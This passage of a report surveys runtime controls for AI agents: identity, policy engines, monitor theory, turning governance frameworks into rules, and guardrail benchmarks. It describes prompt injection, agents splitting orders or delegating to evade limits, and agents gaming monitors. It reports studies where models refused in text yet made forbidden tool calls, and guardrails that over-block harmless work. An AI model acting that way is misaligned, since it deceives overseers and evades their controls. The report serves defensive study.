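The main practical benefit of this division is that the shop can keep its refund limit in one place and apply it consistently to the email agent, the telephone agent and the software its staff use. The main drawback is that they all depend on a single component, so its behaviour during an outage matters a great deal. It is also easy to overlook money paid out through a route that has no enforcement point, because the decision point can still correctly deny every excessive refund request it receives and fill the log with denials.

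### Agent identity

A system cannot enforce a rule about what a particular agent may do unless it can tell which agent is making the request. The €200 limit might apply to the customer-service agent and a €2,000 limit to its supervisor. Anderson's design assumed positive identification of all users at all times, which was a separate problem to solve first.

Organisations deploying agents often have not solved the problem of identifying who is making a request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes how people commonly let agents use their passwords and accounts. If the refund agent logs in as its supervisor, the policy component receives what looks like a supervisor's request and allows the €400. The log then wrongly names the supervisor as the requester, even though every part of the control has worked as designed.

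NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should expire quickly and cover only the task. Many organisations instead use static API keys, which work for anyone who obtains them and often give broad access. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* adds that logs should allow an action to be traced to the agent and then to the human who delegated the authority.

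An agent with a €200 refund limit could get around it by delegating a larger refund to a finance agent with a higher limit. AOS therefore requires that delegated authority never exceed that of the delegating agent, and that each request carry a record of the delegation chain.

An agent can also change while keeping its name. Kaptein and colleagues propose taking a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the agent's definition when the organisation registers the agent. The policy component recomputes the hash at the start of each task and rejects the agent if the two differ, so the organisation must register the agent again after revising its prompt or adding a tool. This detects changes to the definition, but an agent with an unchanged definition can still behave differently from one run to the next.

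Standards for these controls are at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. The centre has since published a summary of the comments, and it invites further feedback on a rolling basis in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identity.

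### The main kinds of control

Most deployed agents need several controls, because each acts at a different place.

| Control | Where it acts | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | At each service the agent logs in to | Its token works for refunds but not for payroll |
| Network gateway | Between the agent's environment and other networks | It can reach the payment provider but not file-sharing sites |
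| Approval gate | Between the tool call and its execution | A supervisor confirms refunds above €200 |
| Input classifier | Before text reaches the model | It flags a customer's email that contains hidden instructions |
| Output classifier | After the model produces text, before delivery | It stops a reply that contains another customer's address |
| Spending and rate limits | At the tool or payment system, using a running count | The agent can refund at most €2,000 a day |
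| Monitoring | Alongside the system, reading its logs | Staff receive an alert about a cluster of refunds to one account |
| Shutdown | In the software or machines that run the agent | An operator revokes the token and stops the process |

Scoped credentials, which apply least privilege, are the most dependable of these for actions the agent never needs to take. They are much less useful for actions that are only sometimes appropriate, since a token that permits refunds also permits mistaken refunds. Operating systems can add lower-level limits. AOS gives the example of seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which requests a program can make to the core of the operating system.

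When a classifier runs affects what it can prevent. AOS objects to designs that put a guardrail only near the final output, because the agent may already have read data or started a process by then. A filter on the refund agent's reply to the customer could stop an offensive email, but it would run too late to stop the payment.

Approval gates are vulnerable to what NIST calls "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A gate on every refund could therefore provide less protection than one on large refunds only. Kaptein and colleagues add that the reviewer needs to know how the agent arrived at the request, since a series of harmless-looking steps may have led to it.

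Shutting down an AI system in the middle of a task can do damage. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a trading agent that stops halfway through a set of trades and leaves a bank exposed to losses. Their framework, developed at Barclays, has four levels of containment before termination. The operator can add monitoring and human checkpoints, let the current task finish but block new plans, withdraw particular tools, or move the agent to an environment where its tools return realistic responses but have no real effect.

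Robots raise a similar problem, because a movement takes time and conditions may change before it ends. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a control layer that keeps monitoring after it allows an action and can interrupt the movement or start a recovery procedure.

### Fixed rules and models used as controls

The €200 limit is a fixed rule that an engineer can read, and it always produces the same decision for the same amount and approval record. But a short list of forbidden phrases would not be enough to recognise emails that try to manipulate the agent, so organisations use a classifier or a second language model.

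*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) combines fixed rules, which identify explicitly restricted behaviour, with language models, which assess cases that depend on context. In its example, an email agent must obtain approval "after email is generated". In the sample log, a language model reads the agent's activity record, finds an entry showing that the email exists, and determines that the condition is met. The workflow then requests a person's approval.

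This seems a poor use of a model. Ordinary code could check for the entry, and an error by the model might prevent the request for approval from going out. A model makes more sense for judging whether the email promises something the company cannot deliver.

Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, so that identical inputs give identical outputs and an auditor can reproduce the result. They allow a model to assess an agent's behaviour, but they treat its assessment as one more step for the fixed policies to evaluate. Even if engineers configure a classifier to return the same score for the same email every time, they may still be unable to predict which emails it will misclassify. A large model therefore cannot meet Anderson's third requirement, and engineers have to measure its error rate in tests.

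### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that watches the steps of a running program and halts it when it is about to break a rule cannot enforce some rules, however well engineers build it. The monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

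Schneider represents a program by the set of all its possible executions, and a policy by a yes-or-no test on that set. A monitor can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each execution separately. For a set of executions Π, there must be a test p such that Π satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every execution σ in Π.
2. If the beginning of an execution fails the test, every continuation of it fails too.
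3. Every execution that fails does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called "safety properties", and they informally require that nothing bad ever happens. For the refund limit, the bad event is an unapproved refund above €200. It happens at a definite step, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

"Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the agent might still reply however long a customer has waited, so the record can't show a violation at any point. Halting the agent would only guarantee that no reply came. Schneider notes that adding a maximum waiting time turns this type of requirement into a safety property, because a violation then occurs as soon as the limit passes without an answer.

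Even so, a monitor may be unable to enforce the deadline. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failure" by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three minutes of a request", because it cannot stop time or prevent the delay. If the shop promises a reply within 24 hours, it needs a mechanism that acts before the deadline, such as one that passes unanswered complaints to staff after 20 hours.

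Fairness across groups fails Schneider's first condition. Suppose the shop wants customers with similar complaints to have the same chance of a refund whatever their nationality. One refused refund cannot show whether the shop meets this standard, because that depends on how the agent treats other customers. Schneider's own example, information flow, fails the condition for a similar reason. Whether a program leaks a secret through its public output depends partly on what that output would have been if the secret had been different.

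The shop could treat a year of refund decisions as one long execution and have a monitor halt the agent when refusal rates for two groups differ by more than five percentage points. But the shop would have replaced fairness with a numerical threshold, and many customers might receive unfair refusals before the gap exceeded it.

When organisations combine monitors, all of their policies apply at once, so adding a fraud classifier to the refund limit can block more refunds but cannot allow one that the limit forbids. A monitor that blocks everything satisfies every safety property, so proof that an agent never broke a rule does not show that the control is useful unless the agent also completed its work.

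### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A customer-service agent often has good reason to read a customer's account or to email someone outside the company. If it reads the account and then sends an email, it may be sending private data to a stranger. Kaptein and colleagues use this example to show the limits of ordinary access control, which would allow both actions because the agent has permission to read the database and permission to send email.

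The basic solution is more than 25 years old. Schneider describes a monitor for the rule "no Send after FileRead". Its two states record only whether the program has read a file. The monitor allows everything until the first read, and after that it allows everything except sending.

That rule would be too strict for the shop, because the agent has to read an account before it can answer most questions about it. A workable version would also consider who will receive the email and how sensitive the data is. Kaptein and colleagues express such rules as a function:

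π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the path (the steps the agent has completed), s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1. Instructions in a prompt do not fit the function because they make violations less likely without evaluating any action.

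The shared information, Σ, is used to detect violations that would not be visible in any single agent's record. In a bank, an advisory agent might read about a confidential deal and then ask a trading agent for help. Together they breach the information barrier between their departments, even though each agent stays within its own permissions.

For data leaks, Kaptein and colleagues suggest dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has encountered by the maximum on the scale. If the agent has read data at level 3 out of 5, any external email scores 0.6. The system then combines the scores from all policies:

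v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

With a second policy at 0.2, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The organisation chooses which totals let the action pass, which stop the task, and which "steer" it, for example by pausing for human approval. The system can keep a short summary of the path, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

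Under this formula, ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a total of about 0.65, so an action could be blocked even though every policy gave it a low score. The total is a true probability only if the policies' violations are independent, which is unlikely when several policies respond to the same email. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes an implementation by Kyvvu, a company with which some of the paper's authors are affiliated, but that software treats the scores as measures of severity because nobody yet has the data to calibrate them as probabilities.

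MI9 takes an approach closer to Schneider's. Its rules are finite-state machines, which move between a limited number of states as events occur and can include time limits. In one example, a request for a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the sequence; otherwise it can report a violation. This prevents an unapproved payment only if the enforcement point holds the transfer during those 60 seconds, which the rule itself does not specify. Without that hold, the payment can go out before the machine reports a violation.

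Wang and colleagues also accept that MI9 may miss a violation when events reach it late or out of order, because they prefer this to halting legitimate work by mistake. That choice is reasonable for an alert but dangerous for an irreversible payment. They tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, not on live agents.

Other proposals change where the check happens or what follows it. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes Agent-C as enforcing the order of actions while the language model is still generating its output. *SARC* (2026) adds a queue for escalated actions that accounts for how long each one can still be reversed.

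All these systems must observe each step separately. An agent that can write and run code might read the database and send the email within one script, which the monitor would record as a single action. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running such code in a sandbox that exposes each operation to the policy check. They also assume that agents do not plan around the monitor. In March 2026 they considered this assumption reasonable but fragile. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA does not make that assumption.

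## Which framework requirements can be enforced at runtime?

A €200 refund limit works as a runtime control because it is written in terms a program can evaluate. Framework requirements rarely are. For example, MAP 1.5 in NIST's framework calls for documented risk tolerances but specifies no amount or action, so a company can satisfy it without producing anything that software could apply.

### From a sentence to a rule

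Suppose the company with the procurement agent satisfies MAP 1.5 by recording that it has "a low tolerance for unsupervised spending". Before an engineer can build a check, somebody has to decide the spending limit, whether it includes tax and delivery, whether it applies to each order or to everything bought for one request, whose approval counts, and what happens when that person is away. Finance and procurement managers should make these decisions because they are accountable for the spending. If they specify only the amount, the engineer will decide the rest while writing the code, possibly without noticing.

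The choices programmers make when automating a rule can change the result completely, even when the rule is a number. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, describes an experiment in which US researchers asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to issue tickets based on speed readings from an hour-long car journey. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit. Among other things, the programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or many.

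They had no legal training, but experienced people disagree too. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into formal logic. When they worked fully independently, none of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. A company translating its own policy has an advantage over these coders because its engineers can ask the managers who set a spending limit what they meant by it, whereas only a court can settle what a copyright provision means.

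Written instructions often lack the detail needed to turn them into enforceable rules. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to their coding agents. Of the 2,116 statements in these files, 1,361 were policies, which required, forbade or set conditions on an action. A computer system could observe compliance with 83% of the policies, but only 26.4% of those observable policies, or about 22% of all policies, could become rules without further information. For example, "Never push to main directly" is complete as written, but "Run the full test suite before committing" omits the command that runs the tests.

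Language models assigned these labels, and people reviewed a sample of 100. The files also deal much more directly with daily operations than a governance framework does, so the share would probably be far lower for a document like NIST's.

### Koch's translation method

Koch, an independent researcher, proposes a method for making the missing decisions explicit. Someone applying it takes an objective from a standard or company policy, rewrites it as a structured rule, judges whether the rule suits runtime enforcement, assigns it to a part of the system or organisation, and names the evidence and the owner. Koch's position paper reports no experiments.

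The structured rule, or "control tuple", has seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is the actor, x the type of action, r the resource or outside effect, φ the condition, δ the decision (allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log), ε the evidence and o the accountable owner. For the €5,000 rule, the actor is the procurement agent, the action is sending a purchase order, and the resource is the company's money. The condition is a total above €5,000 without a recorded approval, and the decision is to escalate. The evidence is an approval log, and the owner might be the head of procurement. If a company has recorded only "a low tolerance for unsupervised spending", it cannot fill in the condition, the decision or the owner, and its managers can see from the blanks what they still have to decide.

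Koch then uses six criteria to judge whether a requirement suits runtime enforcement. The table applies them to the two requirements that differ most.

| Criterion | Human approval above €5,000 | Fair supplier ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Must the control act before the harm occurs? | Yes, because the order commits the money | Often not, because unfairness may show only over many rankings |
| Can software observe the relevant facts beforehand? | Yes, the amount and the approval record | Only partly, because later rankings also matter |
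| Is the rule precise? | Yes | No, because people disagree about what is fair |
| How much social or ethical judgement does it need? | Little | A great deal |
| Is a mistake hard to undo? | Often | Less often, because a reviewer can correct a ranking |
| Does the evidence clearly show compliance? | Yes, in the approval log | Rarely |

Koch does not weight the criteria or set a pass mark. Koch and Wellbrock offer a simpler yes-or-no test. A requirement is a candidate for runtime enforcement if software can observe the event, apply a clear enough rule, and intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task. If the requirement fails any of these conditions but the logs would let someone reconstruct what happened, it belongs mainly in audit. Koch and Wellbrock leave to future work whether different people would reach the same answers, though the copyright experiment suggests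 that they might not.

### The procurement agent's five requirements

Koch applies the method to five requirements for the procurement agent.

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Where the control belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | A restricted vendor directory, plus a check of the vendor's ID before each order |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | An approval gate |
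| The agent can reach only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials set before launch, plus permission checks on particular tools |
| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | The design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something can be attributed and replayed | Medium to high | Logging at runtime, with storage, replay and review afterwards |

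Three of the five combine runtime controls with decisions made before launch, such as limiting the agent's credentials, or with work done afterwards.

Precise rules can still go wrong. Koch and Wellbrock describe an agent that relies on an outdated vendor record and orders from an unapproved supplier. In another example, a block on all vendors outside the catalogue stops a legitimate emergency purchase. In a third, the agent correctly waits for approval, but the log does not show who gave it or what information they had, so even if the purchase was proper, nobody can prove it later. They recommend recording the version of the vendor list and the state of the budget at the time of each decision so that it can be replayed.

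The €5,000 rule has a different weakness. A check on each order meets all six criteria but would miss a purchase that the agent had split into smaller orders. Koch uses the term "policy fidelity" for whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective. The criteria help to decide where a rule belongs, but meeting all of them doesn't guarantee policy fidelity.

Fair ranking is hard to enforce at runtime. The company would first have to choose a meaning of "fair", such as always favouring the lowest price or giving new suppliers a reasonable chance, and these can conflict. Some kinds of unfairness appear only when many decisions are compared, and Schneider's theorem implies that a monitor that judges one execution at a time cannot enforce rules against them. Suppliers can challenge a ranking only after they learn of it. Software could refuse to send any order that lacks a written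 explanation, but it could not reliably check whether the explanation was honest or adequate. Koch and Wellbrock call requirements like this "misplaced" runtime rules, and warn that enforcing them too aggressively can stop useful work without making the system more trustworthy.

### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file format for the rules that govern a deployed agent. Each card lists the actions the agent may take, the actions it must refuse or escalate, the evidence to record, and any temporary exceptions. Tags link the card's sections to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Compliance specialists write the card, and engineers make the system conform to it.

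For example, a card for a bank's payment assistant lets the agent make a payment of up to 2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is reasonably trustworthy, the sanctions check finds nothing, and the customer has paid this recipient before. The agent must escalate if the risk score is high or the payment is 1,000 or more to a new recipient. It must refuse if an identity check fails or the sanctions check finds a match.

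These rules are far more specific than anything in NIST's framework, but they still leave gaps. None of the three rules Mavračić prints covers a low-risk payment of 5,000 to a familiar recipient, which is too large for automatic approval but triggers neither escalation nor refusal. The full card may contain a rule for this case. The checks Mavračić describes for the format confirm that the required sections are present, dates are in order and each rule uses a permitted decision, but they would not reveal whether such a rule exists.

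Mavračić calls the example cards validated because they pass these format checks. Mavračić does not measure how often a system using a card stops a bad payment, and leaves translation into established policy languages to future work. The framework tags add little assurance because the checks require at least one tag per framework on each card but do not test whether the control achieves the clause's purpose.

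The proxies also leave important judgements outside the card. A threshold of 0.70 is only as good as the model that calculates the risk score. A second card, for a medical triage assistant, forbids every action of the type "issue diagnosis", but a check on action type alone would miss a diagnosis written into the text of an ordinary triage recommendation.

### Governance-as-Code

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail checks. Fifteen run before deployment, 14 determine whether a deployment may go ahead, and 14 run afterwards. Half of the last group concern logging. Most of the checks can therefore stop a release, but few could stop an individual action by a system already in use.

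The Act calls for "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number. Paul and Nandy calculate one:

pass mark = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The provider also declares how large a drop it will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one is available, an official standard. The pass mark is the baseline minus the tolerated drop, or the floor if that is higher. For example, if a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks and tolerates a drop of three percentage points, and the floor is 90%, its pass mark is 92%. If it claimed only 91%, its pass mark would be 90%. Providers can therefore lower their pass mark by claiming less, but only down to the floor, so it matters a great deal who sets the floor.

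The Act also requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". To test for bias in generated text, Paul and Nandy send a system the same request many times, changing only an implied characteristic of the customer, such as age or nationality. They measure eight features of the replies, including the tone of the advice, the amount of hedging and the reading level. The system passes if statistical tests find no significant difference in any feature. It could pass while steering older customers towards worse products in similar language, and Paul and Nandy accept that their proxies will miss biases they do not measure. The test can also miss a real difference if the number of requests is too small.

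They compared the checks with manual expert audits of two company systems. The checks reproduced all eight audit findings for an advisory chatbot that handled 12,000 queries a day and all four for a marketing text generator. One of the chatbot findings was that the company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, the chatbot's rate of false answers on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

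The chatbot review took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those hours reviewing failures that the checks had flagged. The results are encouraging but cover only two systems. They show that the checks agreed with the manual audits, which may have missed problems. The checks exclude organisational duties such as quality management, and they assume that someone has already judged whether a system is legally high-risk.

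### Recording where a number came from

Paul and Nandy store the source of each threshold with the result, so that an assessor can challenge it. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach using OSCAL, a NIST format for recording security controls and assessments. It adds fields for the justification of a threshold, the remaining risk the organisation accepts, and any consultation behind the decision. One author founded the company that develops the software.

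The paper's credit-scoring example tests for gender bias with the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline from 1978 under which one group's success rate should be at least 80% of another's. Whether the example passes depends on the calculation: the results table gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes, but the breakdown of rates for men and women gives 0.787, which would fail. For age, the policy sets a lower threshold of 0.50. Recording the source of the gender threshold lets an auditor ask whether a US hiring guideline suits European lending, which the software cannot determine. The check also applies to a whole dataset, so it can halt a model's training but cannot determine whether one refused loan was fair.

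### Letting a model write the rules

Language models can draft rules quickly. Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 607 policies into their rule language for about three cents each. The software accepted all the results as valid rules, but a valid rule can still have the wrong meaning. In a separate test with 38 of the policies, rules that were too narrow missed violations, and rules that were too broad caused 17 of the system's 18 wrong interventions.

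In a small demonstration, *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found silent errors of meaning in three of four accepted translations. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) translated each rule back into ordinary language to look for mistakes. The errors this check missed were dropped conditions or wrong objects in rules that otherwise stayed close to the original wording. If a model dropped "once a manager has approved it" from the procurement policy, the resulting rule could look sensible but permit every large order.

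*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can directly check whether such a translation is correct. The written policy and the formal rule would have to give the same decision in every situation, but an ambiguous sentence does not always give a single decision. Someone who knows the policy's purpose therefore needs to review the rule, preferably by testing it on awkward cases such as the split order.

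### How much governance can become code?

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) argues that NIST's framework, ISO standards, the EU AI Act and audits produce descriptions, procedures and reports, but no binding, machine-readable answer to whether a particular system may operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. Saparning proposes an AI equivalent of the airworthiness certificates that aircraft need.

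Under this proposal, each deployment receives scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings it gains approval only if every score reaches a threshold set for its jurisdiction and field, so a very accurate hospital system would still fail if staff could not reliably override it. Approved systems receive a signed digital certificate that the authorities can revoke before it expires. Insurers could refuse to cover a system without one.

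Saparning correctly points out that NIST leaves the decision to go ahead with a system to the organisation and sets no threshold for it. An outside authority with the power to refuse a certificate would change that, mainly by making the decision legally enforceable. The certificate would add little technical enforcement while the system runs. For example, a certified procurement agent could still split an order unless the conditions of approval included a control that prevented it.

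The scores also face the same difficulty as fair ranking. One score would have to combine discrimination, lost jobs and geopolitical effects. The direction of the scale is also confusing, because Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but approves only systems whose score is high enough. The proposal is a blueprint that has not been tested. Its evidence would consist largely of documents such as system descriptions, test findings, monitoring plans and legal declarations. Digital fingerprints would show whether anyone had altered these documents, but not whether they were accurate originally.

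Koch takes the more moderate position that runtime guardrails suit events that software can observe, rules that are precise, and harms that must be prevented in advance, while design, human review and audit handle the rest. The available evidence fits this view better. Few of NIST's subcategories concern a system in operation, and even Paul and Nandy, who set out to automate legal requirements, run only 14 of their 43 checks after deployment. Their robustness formula also takes its baseline from the provider's documentation.

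How much an organisation can turn into code therefore depends partly on how specific its own documents are. An engineer can write most of a rule from a page that specifies the spending limit, what counts towards it, who may approve exceptions and how long an approval lasts, but almost none of one from a statement about "low tolerance".

The moderate position also has a weakness, because a company could label every awkward requirement a matter for human judgement and then never carry out the review. Koch tries to prevent this by requiring a named owner and a record for each control, but under a voluntary framework nobody outside the company has to check either one.

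The hardest cases are actions that need judgement and are difficult to reverse. Koch would send these to a person, which takes time that an agent's task may not allow. Paul and Nandy address this by sorting actions into three groups. Irreversible actions wait for approval, reversible actions of moderate importance go ahead but must be reviewed by a deadline, and people check a sample of the rest. The procurement agent would need approval before ordering custom-made parts, but it could reserve standard ones and let a manager cancel the reservation later.

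## How well do runtime controls work in tests and in use?

Researchers usually test a guardrail on agent actions that people have labelled as safe or harmful. The guardrail's recall is the share of harmful actions it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Recall means little alone, because a guardrail can reach 100% by flagging everything. Most of this research is on guardrails that use a model to judge what an action means.

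### Recognising harmful actions

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. Trained annotators labelled each action by its likely consequences. They labelled typing a review without posting it as safe, putting an item in a shopping cart as low-risk, and posting the review or deleting an account as high-risk. The dataset contains no deliberate attacks, so it tests whether a guardrail can recognise an ordinary mistake.

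GPT-4o, the best of the leading models of early 2025, chose the right label only 57.5% of the time on average, and most of the models missed more than half of the high-risk actions. The researchers then trained a small open model on part of the data, which raised its recall for high-risk actions from 20% to 76%. Recall was only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which were not in the training data. Typical false alarms included a "Checkout" button that did not yet place an order and the intermediate pages of a passport application. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall unacceptable for payments and legal commitments.

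Prompt injection makes the task harder. In this attack, text that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions meant to redirect it. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on 1,220 steps, 352 of them unsafe, from agents' records that included such attacks. GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe steps, but its overall accuracy of 56% implies that it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which were built to moderate chat, caught only 22% and 2% of the unsafe steps. TS-Guard, which the researchers trained for this task, caught 89% and wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe steps.

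Newer general-purpose models raise far fewer false alarms. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 12 of the same 868 safe steps and GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 13, or about 1.5% each. These figures do not show how many harmful steps either model would catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse, blocking 239 of the 321 safe steps that contained a particular marker but only two of the other 547. It was probably reacting to the marker rather than the action, so its false-alarm rate in a real company would depend on how often harmless records contain similar text.

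### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Many safety tests examine only what a model writes. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse in writing also refrain from acting. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools from fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and asked the models to misuse sensitive data. Removing duplicates and errors left 17,420 runs.

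In some runs, the prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised. In 219 of these runs (about 5% of the attacks with that prompt), the model refused in its reply but carried out the forbidden action through tool calls. When the prompt instead encouraged the use of tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them. In such cases, an output classifier that checked only the replies would have received refusals.

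With safety instructions, GPT-5.2 attempted nothing forbidden in 73% of attacks, up from 31% without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 95%, up from 80%. DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 38%. An organisation that relies on instructions alone therefore gets very different protection depending on its model, and may lose some of that protection when it switches models.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested fixed rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. With a neutral prompt, these rules cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often, although the experiment was too small to detect a change of less than about 10 points. In one run, a Claude model identified a request as manipulation but made the calls anyway, reasoning that the access controls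 would permit or block them. The controls blocked the calls, which would have succeeded without them.

The same rules flagged 3.8% of 3,887 legitimate runs. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to request more data than it needed. False alarms therefore depend on the agent as well as the rule. The test was strict, because in four of the six fields any call to a data tool during an attack counted as forbidden. The researchers were also testing their own enforcement software.

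*RAIL Guard* (2026) found less divergence between agents' words and actions. Agents made unsafe calls in 10.6% of cases, but without first refusing in text. Guardrails raised the share of safe behaviour from 89.4% to 92.9%, while task completion stayed between 34% and 38%. In the 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, it never switched to a different unsafe call. This is some evidence against the concern that a blocked agent will look for another route, but 31 cases are too few to settle the question.

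### Effects on whole tasks

A guardrail's response to a problem can matter as much as how well it detects one. Mou and colleagues compared two responses, both using TS-Guard, with a GPT-4o agent on tasks in which attackers had planted instructions.

| Response to a suspicious step | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the whole run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
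| Tell the agent what is wrong before it acts | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Explaining the problem to the agent stopped nearly as many attacks as ending the run did, and it let the agent complete about twice as many of its users' tasks. In another test, with a different model as the agent, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received only a safety rating and 7% when it received the full analysis. But Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes don't take the feedback into account, so irreversible payments would still need an enforcement point.

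Guardrails also differ in how much harmless work they disturb. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two guardrails, which interrupted 2.6% and 24.7% of harmless episodes. The agent still reached a safe outcome after 92% of the first guardrail's blocks and 65% of the second's. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers judged that guardrails had made 129 of 300 coding-agent runs safer. In 55 runs the intervention left some harmless work unfinished, and in seven the guardrail introduced a new problem.

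A guardrail that judges single actions well may not make whole tasks safer. The best guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly. When it supervised an agent through full tasks on a computer, it reduced unsafe completions only slightly and left the share of tasks completed safely unchanged, at about 62%. The guardrail tended to misjudge the same actions as the agent. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found more benefit from a guardrail, which corrected 19.9% of agents' failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Over half of the stronger models' failures in that test were required tool calls that the agent never made, which a control that only blocks actions cannot fix.

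Checks placed just before an action takes effect have had mixed results. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed-rule checks increased task success as well as safety, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted records the agent needed later. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from similar checks on customer-service tasks. Rules that depend on earlier steps are harder to evaluate. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), existing test sets mostly lack the approvals and timestamps that such rules need. These test sets therefore cannot show whether a running total would catch the procurement agent's split order.

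Fixed rules cause little delay. In *AgentWall* (2026), a rule check took 0.2 milliseconds on average, while tools typically take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to run. That test had only ten cases, and in one of them the software denied a command that it should have referred to the user. Guardrails that run a model take longer. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that nearly all the guardrails it tested slowed agents that control physical devices. Needless blocking was a bigger problem than delay. One guardrail flagged 27% of safe instructions, and the agent's completion rate fell from 62% to 45%.

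In some settings a refusal can itself do serious harm. *SentryBench* (2026), which concerns agents in public safety, states the trade-off formally. Let Δ be the average harm from attacks that a more cautious policy prevents, N the number of scenarios, R the urgent legitimate requests that it refuses, and cᵢ the harm from refusing request i. Caution fails to reduce total harm if

Δ ≤ (1/N) Σ cᵢ, summed over R.

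An emergency dispatcher's agent could meet this condition after a few refusals, but a shop's refund agent probably would not, since a delayed refund is easy to fix.

### An illustration: when harmful actions are rare

Test sets contain a large share of harmful actions because researchers need enough of them to measure recall. In ordinary use, harmful actions may be very rare, in which case an alarm is much more likely to be false than it was in testing.

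Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These invented rates are better than most of the measured results above.

| Average per day | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
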